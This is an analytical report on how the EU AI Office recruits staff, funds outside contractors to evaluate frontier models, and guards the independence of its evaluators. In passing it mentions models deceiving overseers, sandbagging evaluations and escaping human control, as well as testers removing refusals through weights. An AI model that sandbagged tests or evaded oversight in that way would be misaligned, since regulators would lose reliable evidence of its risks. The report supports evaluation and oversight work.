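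Pay is the most obvious problem. Transformer found that job adverts for the Office in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year. EU staff pay a low tax to the EU institutions instead of national income tax, and some receive extra allowances for their families or living abroad. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector. But technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, at least eight times the Office's highest advertised salary.

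The Commission can't do much about this for an individual recruit. András Baneth, a consultant who specialises in EU staffing, blames rigid pay scales. The 2025 vacancy notice for a temporary agent, to be a team leader with at least five years' legal experience, is an example. The recruit would normally start at AD5, the lowest administrator grade, unless a recent or planned competition in the field set a different grade. The Commission could raise this to AD6 or AD7 because of the recruit's experience or labour market conditions, but to AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances".

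Still, low pay hasn't stopped the Office from recruiting good people. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK's AI Security Institute. Some specialists will accept a large pay cut for work they think is important, and the AI Office can offer them the chance to enforce a law, which the UK institute can't. Relying on such people probably works better for a few dozen hires than it would for several hundred.

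Slow hiring may do as much damage as low pay, because it loses people who have already decided to apply. Risto Uuk, who leads EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for the Office's first recruitment round closed on 27 March 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Nearly nine months later, the European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) described that recruitment as still under way.

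The latest round will also be slow. Recruits can start in January 2027 at the earliest, almost four months after the September deadline, and some may wait until the end of that year. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they will double between the deadline and the first recruit's start.

The citizenship rule excludes many otherwise obvious candidates. London has one of the world's largest concentrations of AI researchers, but British citizens can't apply. The UK's institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs, which is one reason it has grown faster. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality is very small. Many of the best move to the United States for higher pay, and those who stay in Europe often prefer cities such as Paris or Amsterdam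 to Brussels.

The effect of national balance on hiring is harder to judge. Transformer reports that pressure to represent all 27 member states has slowed hiring further. The Commission encourages applications from countries underrepresented among its staff, and the 2025 notice names 15, including Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. But it also rules out reserving jobs for any nationality and promises to recruit strictly on merit. Baneth doubts there is a formal requirement and suspects "an implicit political desire" for a mix of nationalities. That could make managers hesitate to hire a fifth German or a fourth French candidate, but nobody has shown how often this happens.

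At least two people left the Office for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. That would be about 7% of a group the size of the 27 technology specialists. The institute is also a public body, so the Office isn't losing people only to the salaries of AI companies.

### The empty senior posts

In June 2024, the newly opened Office had a director, Lucilla Sioli, and heads for four of its five units, but no head of the safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024).

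The safety unit had no appointed head for about a year and a half after the Office opened. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) named Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members of the European Parliament who had led its work on the AI Act, for the post. The Commission eventually chose Matthieu Delescluse, who has two decades of experience in digital policy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, first reported the appointment on 19 December 2025. The post was therefore empty while independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice and when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply.

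Finding a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission first looked among its own staff, according to MLex's *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, objected that the Commission would struggle to find an official with the right credentials. They argued that the adviser would strongly influence hiring, and that the Office would find it hard to attract scientists without a well-qualified one. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later.

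Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, became Lead Scientific Advisor as enforcement began in the summer of 2026, more than two years after the Office opened. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the scientific assessment, testing and evaluation of general-purpose models. He is the kind of outside scientist that Petropoulos and Reddel wanted. The Office chose its first 27 technology specialists before he arrived, but he could help with the next 40 hires.

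Kilian Gross headed the compliance unit from the start and was also the Office's deputy director. He and his team had drafted the original proposal for the AI Act, according to EBRAINS's *Kilian Gross*. In November 2025 the Commission announced that he would run a different directorate, according to MLex's *Kilian Gross named director for emerging digital technologies at EU Commission* (2025). He now works on supercomputers, chips and quantum technology. Less than a year before its enforcement powers took effect, the Office lost one of the people who knew the law best.

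### Is the six-year limit a problem?

The main argument against the limit is that enforcement can take longer than six years. The Commission opened its competition investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and imposed a fine almost seven years later, in 2017. The EU's highest court didn't settle the case until 2024. If a case under the AI Act took that long, no contract agent who worked on it at the start could still be there at the end. Their successors would have the files, but would find it harder to learn why earlier staff distrusted a particular test or what a provider's engineers had told the team in a meeting.

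Staff hired together will also reach the six-year limit together. If the technology specialists from the 2024 rounds stay that long, most will have to leave in about 2030 or 2031. Those who join in 2027 will follow in 2033. Some may become permanent officials by passing a competition, but the Office can't count on that.

Contract agents' jobs are insecure well before the sixth year. New Commission staff spend their first nine months on probation, which is three-quarters of a contract agent's first contract. Someone with a permanent job and a family might reasonably refuse to move to Brussels on those terms. Contract agents also know they will need another job, and the companies they supervise are among the most likely employers. The Commission applies conflict-of-interest rules to the jobs they take after leaving, but these rules can't stop them from thinking about their next employer while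 they are still at the Commission.

On the other hand, fixed terms bring in people with recent experience. Someone who left an AI company in 2024 has never worked on the models it builds today, and a regulator that kept the same specialists for 20 years would need to keep retraining them. A few years in Brussels may also appeal to researchers who want to do public service without becoming career officials.

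Contract agents should also be quicker to recruit. They don't have to win an open competition for permanent officials, and the Commission doesn't have to offer the jobs first to existing officials, few of whom are likely to be machine learning specialists. Even so, the nine-month wait in 2024 suggests that recruiting them can still be slow.

Permanent contracts wouldn't guarantee continuity. Gross had worked at the Commission for more than 25 years, but he left the Office after about 18 months because the Commission gave him a different job. The two people who went to the UK institute also left long before any six-year limit could apply. So far, recruiting and keeping specialists has been a bigger problem for the Office than having to let them go, and the one-year first contract probably contributes more to that problem than the six-year limit does. The limit will start to matter around 2030,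 when the first specialists have to leave and take with them what they learned from the first investigations.

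## What have outside organisations been hired to do?

In 2025 the AI Office invited outside organisations to bid for about €9 million of work on the risks of general-purpose AI models. The winners are outside contractors, not contract agents. They model risks, build tests and brief officials.

The European Commission's call for tenders, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, ties the work to the enforcement powers in Articles 89, 92 and 93. The contractors give technical help with monitoring compliance, especially with assessing the risks that models pose across the EU. Werner (2025) reports in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* that the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the work.

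### The six lots

The Commission split the tender into six lots that organisations could bid for separately. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives an estimated value for each lot. Its author works for a firm that helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

- Lot 1, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (€1.8 million): whether models help people to make or use such weapons
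- Lot 2, cyber offence (€2 million): whether models can find security holes, write hacking tools or enlarge the scale of attacks
- Lot 3, loss of control (€1.8 million): whether models are becoming too autonomous or deceptive for people to control
- Lot 4, harmful manipulation (€1.2 million): whether models can harm people through persuasive conversation or deceptive advice
- Lot 5, sociotechnical risks (€1.2 million): wider harms such as discrimination and threats to free speech or health
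- Lot 6, an "agentic evaluation interface" (€1.08 million): software for testing AI agents, which are models that take actions, for instance in a web browser

These figures add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a listing on the Romanian public contracts site licitatia.ro, put the estimate at €9.33 million when the full call came out on 10 July 2025. The reason for the €250,000 difference is unclear. Both totals date from before the bidding, and the signed contracts may be worth less if bidders competed on price.

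The first three lots account for 62% of the €9.08 million, and sociotechnical risks (lot 5) for 13%. This split will not reassure people who fear the Office will neglect fundamental rights, particularly since lot 5 covers several very different harms with less money than lot 1 has for weapons. But national regulators and courts already deal with discrimination, whereas hardly any public body in Europe has experience of testing whether a model could escape human control.

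### What the contractors provide

The five risk lots share a list of services, but the amount of each service varies by lot. An invented example about cyberattacks shows how the services fit together.

The contractors first organise risk-modelling workshops with the AI Office. A risk model sets out the steps between a model's abilities and serious harm. Suppose a workshop considers a small criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The gang has to find a weakness, write code to exploit it, spread through the hospital's network and lock the files. The participants conclude that such gangs can already do everything except spread through a well-defended network. This becomes the risk scenario. They then agree on a threshold, such as treating the danger as serious if a model can spread through half of a set of test networks.

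The thresholds guide the later work on evaluations. The call does not present them as legal limits, so a provider does not automatically break the law if its model crosses one.

Next, the contractors develop new tests that the Commission keeps private. In the example, they would build imitation hospital networks and measure how far a model gets in each.

Contractors also fit existing public tests into the risk model. Running a public test is often simple, but its score may have little to do with the scenario. A well-known set of hacking puzzles might cover finding weaknesses and writing code, which the gang can already do, but not spreading through a network. Contractors have to work out which step a test measures and what score should worry the Office.

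Each contractor must then write a reference procedure and a reporting template for using its tests to assess risk. The procedure could specify how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, so that officials can compare two models fairly. It could also reduce the effect of staff turnover, since a contract agent who joins in 2027 should be able to repeat a test that a departed colleague ran in 2026.

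The Commission can order more complex evaluations as needed, including red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards, and uplift studies. In an uplift study, one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. This is closer to what the regulator cares about than a score on a set of questions, because a model may answer difficult questions correctly and still add little to what people can find online. But uplift studies are slow and expensive, because somebody has to recruit the participants and, for some biological tasks, supervise them in a laboratory.

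The last service is a regular briefing on new models, sources of risk, elicitation techniques, safeguards and incidents, to supplement the Office's own monitoring. If a briefing reports a better way to elicit models' abilities, the Office may have to retest a model that looked safe six months earlier, even though the provider has not changed it.

Lot 6 supports the other five with software, help with cloud infrastructure and a method for running many kinds of tests. A question-and-answer test needs little more than questions and a way to grade the answers, but a test of an agent needs a simulated computer, a record of everything the agent does and a way to reset the computer between attempts. If each contractor built its own setup for this, the Office could end up with five incompatible systems.

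The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), published in July while the tender was open, describes tests that government AI safety institutes ran together. The Office was one of three members of their international network to run the tests of agents' cybersecurity skills, so at least some of its staff had first-hand experience of the kind of testing they were trying to buy.

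### Why the new tests are private

A public test becomes less reliable as its questions spread. Copies can end up in the training data for new models, and a model trained on the answers will appear more capable than it is. A model can also appear less dangerous than it is if its provider knows which dangerous requests the regulator will try and trains it to refuse those but not similar ones. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because engineers naturally fix the failures they can see.

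Some tests are also too dangerous to publish. A detailed set of questions about making a pathogen, with the correct answers for grading, could help someone make one.

But the tests may not stay private for long. When the Office tests a model through an API, its questions go to the provider's computers, where the provider could keep a copy. The Office could ask the provider not to, hold some questions back, or keep writing new ones, which is the safest option but also the most expensive.

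Keeping tests private also makes errors harder to find. SecureBio could correct the misleading virology result for OpenAI's o3 because it had written the test, but outside researchers can't correct results from a test they have never seen. If the Commission proposed a fine, the provider might get to see the test, since its lawyers would surely ask how it worked. The Office should therefore have each test checked by someone who didn't build it before relying on it in a case.

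Public tests are useful here because other researchers have looked for their flaws, and providers may have published their models' scores on them. If a model does badly on a private test but well on a comparable public one, officials have a reason to examine both.

### Who won

The winners of lot 1 have given the most detail. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI safety research and red-teaming, leads the consortium. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI contributes expertise in AI governance and risk modelling. The three subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and EquiStamp for engineering the tests. Over three years, the group will provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of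 frontier models.

SecureBio (2026) describes its four tasks: fitting its existing tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework; writing new tests for biological threats that current ones miss; checking the quality of the tests and measuring how human experts perform on them; and building software to make testing more consistent. The comparison with experts will be particularly valuable, since Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one.

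The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reports that the Commission has hired METR, EquiStamp and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks developments in AI, to work on loss-of-control risk. The newspaper, which used EU procurement records, says the contracts date from late 2025 and that the researchers will build tools to help officials judge how the risk is changing. It does not say which organisation leads or how the three divide the work.

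Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on lot 5 with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028. The team will design risk models, tests and a "technical compliance toolkit", and report regularly on new risks.

It is unclear who won lots 2 and 6, or who leads lot 4, where FAR.AI will do red-teaming as a subcontractor. Lot 2 is the most important of the three because it is the largest and covers cyberattacks, which have become a more pressing worry since Anthropic's Mythos model appeared.

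In July 2025, SamuelK complained that standard consultants kept winning AI contracts because they knew the paperwork, while organisations with expertise in AI safety didn't apply. SamuelK's firm stood to gain from encouraging new bidders, but the complaint is plausible. This time the Commission hired specialists, at least for weapons and loss of control. For sociotechnical risks it chose a consultancy with research partners, which makes sense for a subject that needs lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers.

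### What outside contractors can offer

The tender gives the Office access to people it can't employ. Contract agents must be EU citizens, but METR, based in California, and EquiStamp are both American. According to SamuelK, subcontractors are exempt from the tender's rules on which countries may take part but must still pass checks on sanctions and exclusion.

Contractors also bring tests they have spent years developing. The Office would need biologists, software engineers and a lot of time to reproduce the Virology Capabilities Test. By hiring SecureBio, it can start with that test and spend its money on what the test doesn't cover.

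Outsourcing doesn't appear to have been faster than recruitment. The full call came out in July 2025, bids were due on 25 August, and Technopolis started in January 2026, about six months after the call. The contract agents in the July 2026 recruitment round also can't start until about six months after their call. But a successful bidder can begin with a complete team, while the Office may take all of 2027 to fill its 40 jobs.

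The pool of specialist organisations is small. EquiStamp works on weapons and loss of control, and FAR.AI on weapons and manipulation. SecureBio already had a contract for biological tests with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SaferAI has a contract worth about £64,000 to review the UK AI Security Institute's risk assessment methods, according to Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site. The government awarded it without a competition, saying that only one supplier could do the work.

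This overlap lets governments share the cost of developing tests, and a contractor can apply what it learned on one project to the next. But if SecureBio has misunderstood how someone would make a biological weapon, the EU and the US may both adopt the mistake. Getting the same result gives them little assurance that it is correct, because they relied on the same supplier.

### How many people does €9 million buy?

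The FAR.AI and Technopolis Group projects each last three years. If the projects for all six lots do, the tender is worth about €3 million a year, an average of €0.5 million per lot. The table uses the estimated value of each lot rather than this average, and an assumed cost of €150,000 a year for one full-time specialist, including salary, social contributions and the employer's overheads.

| Lot | Known contractors | Estimated value per year | Full-time specialists |
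|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | FAR.AI (leader), SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, EquiStamp | €600,000 | 4.0 |
| 2. Cyber offence | Unclear | €667,000 | 4.4 |
| 3. Loss of control | METR, EquiStamp, Epoch AI | €600,000 | 4.0 |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI (subcontractor), leader unclear | €400,000 | 2.7 |
| 5. Sociotechnical | Technopolis (leader), TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, academics | €400,000 | 2.7 |
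| 6. Software for testing agents | Unclear | €360,000 | 2.4 |
| Total | | €3.03 million | 20.2 |

The result depends heavily on the assumed salary. The money would pay for 30 specialists at €100,000 each, or 12 at €250,000. The budget must also cover computing, travel and any uplift studies. If those took a third of it, the rest would pay for about 13 specialists at the original €150,000.

The safety unit has more than 40 staff, according to figures in Pisonero Hernández, so the contractors add perhaps a third to a half to its size. That is a lot for the Office but very little compared with the companies it oversees. A leading AI company could spend €3 million a year on just three of its best-paid technical staff.

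The money is also spread thinly within each lot. Six organisations share lot 1, so an equal split would give each €100,000 a year, less than the assumed cost of one person. Most probably contribute part of a few people's time. This can work well for a workshop or a review of someone else's test, but is less suitable for a large uplift study or for retesting every important model as soon as it appears.

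If METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months held for the whole three-year contract, models' time horizons would double ten times, growing about a thousandfold. This is not a forecast, but even a much slower trend would make some tests from 2026 useless by 2028. The Office would be unwise to spend most of the budget on tests in the first year and leave little to replace them.

Contractors also need supervision. Officials have to attend the workshops, decide whether the tests are good enough and act on the briefings. If each lot takes half of one specialist's time, supervision will take up three full-time people out of the Office's few dozen.

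### Contractors on the compliance side

Several contracts in the compliance unit's area help companies understand or apply the law. The Commission put out a tender for the AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions about the Act. According to BABL AI's *European Commission Launches Tender to Establish AI Act Service Desk*, the Commission planned to open the desk in summer 2025, with answers in every official EU language, and could keep it running through 2028.

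In another tender, the European Commission sought a contractor to build and maintain two public chatbots, one to explain people's rights under the Digital Services Act and one to help small companies and start-ups with the AI Act. The chatbots could give officials more time for investigations, but they won't help assess whether a frontier model is dangerous.

Contractors had a more sensitive role in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Technopolis Group says it helped the AI Office prepare the Code and that its work on sociotechnical risks builds on this experience. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about 1,000 people took part in plenary sessions and workshops, according to the Future of Life Institute. Organising that many people was a large job for an office with around 85 staff in December 2024.

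Organisers can influence a drafting process even if they write none of the text. They may affect who speaks at a workshop, how long people have to comment and which comments reach the drafters. Technopolis doesn't describe its tasks in enough detail to show whether it had this kind of influence.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving large technology companies privileged access to the drafting. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, their investigation found that US companies made up nearly half of the organisations at special workshops for model providers. About 350 organisations from civil society, universities and European business had fewer opportunities to participate and learned little about what the providers had discussed. Google, by contrast, complained that other participants "heavily outweighed" the developers.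 The Commission replied that everyone had the same opportunities to take part.

The lack of information about the workshops is a better objection than the large share of US companies, which proves little because a workshop for model providers will naturally include many of them. Participants can't answer an argument they haven't heard, and they can't tell whether a later change to the text came from good evidence or from lobbying. The Commission's reply about equal opportunities doesn't address this. The criticism was about the companies' access to the process, not about Technopolis, but any contractor that helps run such meetings should keep a public record of who attended and what they discussed.

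### What has come out of the contracts so far

The contractors had been working for about seven months when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Most of what they have published describes the work ahead. The Commission asked for private tests, so the lack of published ones is little evidence of how far the contractors have progressed.

In February 2026, nine of the Office's own staff, including Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the safety unit, published *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* in the journal Science with two researchers from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. Among other things, the paper compares more and less demanding versions of the same type of evaluation, where the more demanding version might use more samples or more advanced techniques (European Commission, 2026). The paper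 did not come from the tender, but it suggests that the Office has people who can tell a good test from a bad one, as an intelligent customer must.

Outsiders still can't tell how many tests the contractors have delivered, whether the software for testing agents works, or whether any of this work has contributed to an investigation. The Commission could publish the number of finished tests, the reporting templates and a short account of how it checks the contractors' work without revealing any test questions.

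The thresholds are a harder case. If the Commission publishes them, a provider may aim to score just below them. If it keeps them secret, a provider can't know what level of risk the Commission considers acceptable until the Commission objects. The best compromise is probably to publish the scenarios and the general level of ability that would cause concern, but keep the tasks and exact scores private.

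## What may outsiders decide, and how is their independence protected?

Outsiders can test models for the AI Office and advise it, but only the Commission can decide that a provider has broken the law and impose a fine. Article 62 of the Financial Regulation, the law on how the EU spends its budget, forbids the Commission to outsource by contract "tasks involving the exercise of public authority and discretionary powers of judgement".

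Exercising public authority means using the power to bind or punish others, for instance by ordering a company to withdraw a model. Discretionary judgement means choosing between several lawful options, such as a larger or smaller fine. The Commission can therefore pay outsiders to test an AI model, build a risk model or give an opinion on how dangerous the AI model is, but it must decide for itself what action to take.

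Unlike outside contractors, contract agents are employed by the Commission, so they can help it use its powers from the inside.

### An imagined case

Suppose a provider reports that its model succeeds in fewer than half of its attempts at a certain cyberattack and releases the model without extra safeguards. An outside contractor repeats the test 100 times for the AI Office. The model succeeds 46 times and fails 42 times, and the test software crashes in the other 12 attempts. The contractor leaves out the crashes and reports a success rate of 52% (46 of 88). Staff conclude that the provider underestimated the risk, and the Commission fines it.

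This complies with the Financial Regulation, because the contractor supplied only a number. But if the contractor had counted the crashes as failures, the rate would have been 46% and there might have been no case. Either choice could be right, depending on whether faulty software or the model caused the crashes. Staff can settle the question if they are able to interpret the records of those 12 attempts. Otherwise the contractor has made the decisive judgement, even though the Commission imposes the fine.

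The provider would probably catch this mistake, since it can see the evidence and reply before the Commission fines it. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because if the contractor wrongly counts the crashes as failures and reports 46%, the AI Office may drop the matter and the provider has no reason to complain. The Office should check reassuring results at least as carefully as alarming ones. It should also agree before the test starts on how to treat crashes, and ask for the full records as well as the score.

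### When an evaluation can start and what access it brings

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate any general-purpose model when the provider's information has gaps, but the Commission can investigate systemic risks only in models that the Act classes as having systemic risk. Before requesting access, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. Like a request for information, a request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the possible fines.

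The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) supplies the detail. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), eight days after the enforcement powers themselves. The Commission can ask for several kinds of access:

- an API
- source code, the program instructions behind the model
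- weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let testers study its inner workings or retrain it to stop refusing requests
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the system's state, which testers can inspect and change while they interact with the model

The Commission can ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, as long as it suits the purpose of the evaluation. It can also set a minimum speed for this access, so a provider can't delay a large test by limiting the number of queries.

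Access through an API is often not enough. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites METR's test of OpenAI's o3. METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging", where a model deliberately underperforms, and that it lacked information needed to interpret the results. Uuk also wanted an explicit right to test versions of a model without safeguards. The final text doesn't mention such versions, but employee-level access would probably include them if the provider's staff use them.

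Weights are also among a provider's most valuable secrets, and anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, therefore wanted the Commission to prefer access through an API and treat deeper access as exceptional. That approach is sensible for most tests. When testers need the weights, they could work with them on the provider's computers, which avoids creating another copy to protect.

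The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging of the AI Office's tests, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. CCIA Europe objected that providers need logs to detect intruders and that the AI Act itself requires them to keep their models secure. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) warned that without a record of the tests, the Commission may struggle to justify a measure based on them. The Commission could avoid this by keeping its own log, but the regulation doesn't require it to.

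### How the Commission chooses independent experts

The Commission can choose the independent experts who run an evaluation on its behalf in three ways:

- through a public call for applications, from which it may build a standing list
- directly from the scientific panel
- through a procurement procedure

Under the third route, an outside contractor could also become an independent expert. If the AI Office chose one of the organisations that already build its tests, the same people might design a test, run it and report the result, and the Office would need somebody else to check their work.

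When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment.

They must also keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security, which the Commission must assess before appointing them. They have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, even after the work ends.

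A provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert's appointment but can't veto it. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This standard is high, but a lower one would let companies delay an evaluation by challenging every expert in turn.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and accepted comments until 9 April. The table compares the draft, as described by respondents and in PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026), with the text the Commission adopted in July.

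| Issue | March draft | What respondents wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks, up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Access to models | A broad list, including employee-level access | CCIA Europe: API first; Actuarial Association of Europe: only what is necessary and proportionate | The broad list stays, but access must be "appropriate" to the evaluation |
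| Logging | Providers may have to "disable and remove" it | CCIA Europe: keep logging; Uuk: keep the power to disable it | Providers may have to "disable" it |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | Declaration, but no rule on publishing it |
| Objections to experts | No formal route | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object | Reasoned observations, without a veto |
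| Direct appointment from the panel | Allowed | CCIA Europe: require open procurement instead | Allowed |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | CCIA Europe: only on significant new evidence | "At any time" is gone, but the grounds are still broad |
| Urgent measures before a case opens | Allowed, including keeping a model off the market | CCIA Europe: remove; Uuk: extend to open cases | Allowed, still only before a case opens |

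The Commission gave the companies some of what they wanted on deadlines and objections but kept nearly all of its powers. It also rejected Uuk's request to publish a summary of each evaluation's findings, so the public may never learn that a model passed, or how hard the test was.

The Actuarial Association of Europe pointed out that the draft covered experts' independence and confidentiality in some detail but not their technical competence. Uuk asked for proven experience in evaluating models. The final text leaves the criteria to each call for applications. The Commission should make these criteria demanding, because an expert with no ties to industry could clear a dangerous model if they don't know how to elicit its abilities.

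### The scientific panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and most are academics. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. Other members include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. Eleven members come from outside the EU and the European Economic Area, just under the one-fifth limit. The panel can therefore include people the AI Office couldn't hire as contract agents.

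The panel advises the Office on which models pose systemic risk, helps it develop evaluation methods and supports national authorities on request. For each task, the Commission can appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* provides for paying these three only when the AI Office has requested the task. All members can claim travel expenses.

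The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. A majority of members must support an alert, which means 31 if all 60 seats are filled. Once the AI Office has all the information it asks for, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Office, but the regulation doesn't provide for paying them to do so. Serious alerts take a lot of work, so the lack of pay may discourage the warnings the Office most needs, which are those about risks it hasn't noticed.

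Getting evidence is also difficult. A rapporteur who wants confidential information from a provider needs the backing of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office can still refuse the request as unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors may see what the provider sends. An alert needs the votes of 31 members, at least 28 of whom would not have seen that evidence.

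Panel members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. Limiting the ban to such contracts is sensible, since anyone who pays for ChatGPT has a contract with OpenAI. The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancy and research funding over the past five years, as well as current investments. Members must also disclose relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes the completed declarations.

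Past employment is allowed, which is why Brundage can serve. The bar applies to the member personally, so it doesn't clearly exclude someone whose employer works with providers. Hjalmar Wijk, another member, has worked at METR, which has tested models with several providers.

These rules do less to keep the panel independent of the AI Office. Panel member Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, which leads the Office's contract on weapons risks. The Commission's list of members, updated in November 2026, also includes Alessandro Abate, the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Neither role breaks the bar on ties to providers. But Gleave should stay out of any advice on FAR.AI's tests, and Abate would be in an awkward position if the panel wanted to warn the Office about a risk that the Office's own testing had missed. The panel's secretariat, which the Office runs with the Joint Research Centre, is responsible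 for managing such conflicts.

### Are the rules for outside contractors weaker?

Outside contractors come under a different rule, on "professional conflicting interests". Under the 2024 version of the Financial Regulation, as quoted on the European Union Agency for Railways' *Professional conflicting interests* page, a contractor has such an interest if its past or present work affects, or risks affecting, its ability to do the job independently, impartially and objectively.

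| | Panel member | Independent expert | Outside contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current work for a provider | Barred if it could affect independence | Must be independent of providers throughout the appointment | No automatic bar; depends on the effect on the contract |
| Past work for a provider | Must declare it, going back five years | Commission considers at least 12 months | Commission considers whether it affects the contract |
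| Public declaration of interests | Yes | Declaration, but no rule on publishing it | None under the general rule |

The general rule for contractors is therefore less strict than the panel's, although individual contracts may contain stricter terms. This is odd, because the contractors build the tests on which a case may depend, while most panel members only give advice.

The weaker rule matters because most of the few organisations that can test frontier models, such as METR, have also worked with the companies that build them. Even an evaluator that takes no fee may depend on a company for early access to its models, and might soften its criticism to keep that access. Uuk notes that a rule about formal contracts misses such ties, including research funding and access to computing.

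The reply is that evaluators gain their skill and access through this work. Someone who has never tested an unreleased frontier model is unlikely to do it well the first time, and until recently only the companies could offer the chance. Even Uuk, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules on AI, says experience at a provider could be "a genuine asset". He proposed letting people move straight from providers into evaluation until August 2028. After that, a conflict of interest involving any provider in the previous 12 months would disqualify them.

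Uuk compares the AI rules with those of the European Medicines Agency, which restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. But that agency can draw on many doctors and scientists in hospitals and universities who can study a medicine without working for its manufacturer, while AI has far fewer independent specialists.

This is a good argument against banning everyone who has worked with a provider, but not against narrower limits. METR should not judge Anthropic's safety report on a model if METR reviewed that report for Anthropic. The Office could give that report to another contractor, and METR could still assess models it hasn't worked on. Evaluators will also depend less on companies' goodwill if the Commission uses Article 92 to obtain access for them.

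CCIA Europe worries about a different conflict, in which one expert evaluates several competing providers and leaks their secrets. It complains that nothing in the draft prevents this, and the final text doesn't either. Strict security is a better safeguard than using a separate expert for each provider, which would soon exhaust the supply of experts and make it harder to compare models.

### The BlackRock inquiry

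In the best-known precedent, the Commission awarded BlackRock Investment Management a contract in 2020 to study how EU banking rules could take account of environmental, social and governance objectives. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, managed investments in banks and fossil fuel companies that new rules might affect. Members of the European Parliament and campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

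BlackRock bid €280,000 for work that the Commission had valued at up to €550,000. Officials thought the price suspiciously low and asked whether the company received state aid and obeyed labour and environmental law. The European Ombudsman (2020) found that they should also have considered whether BlackRock was bidding low to influence rules that affected its business and to see from the inside how the Commission made them.

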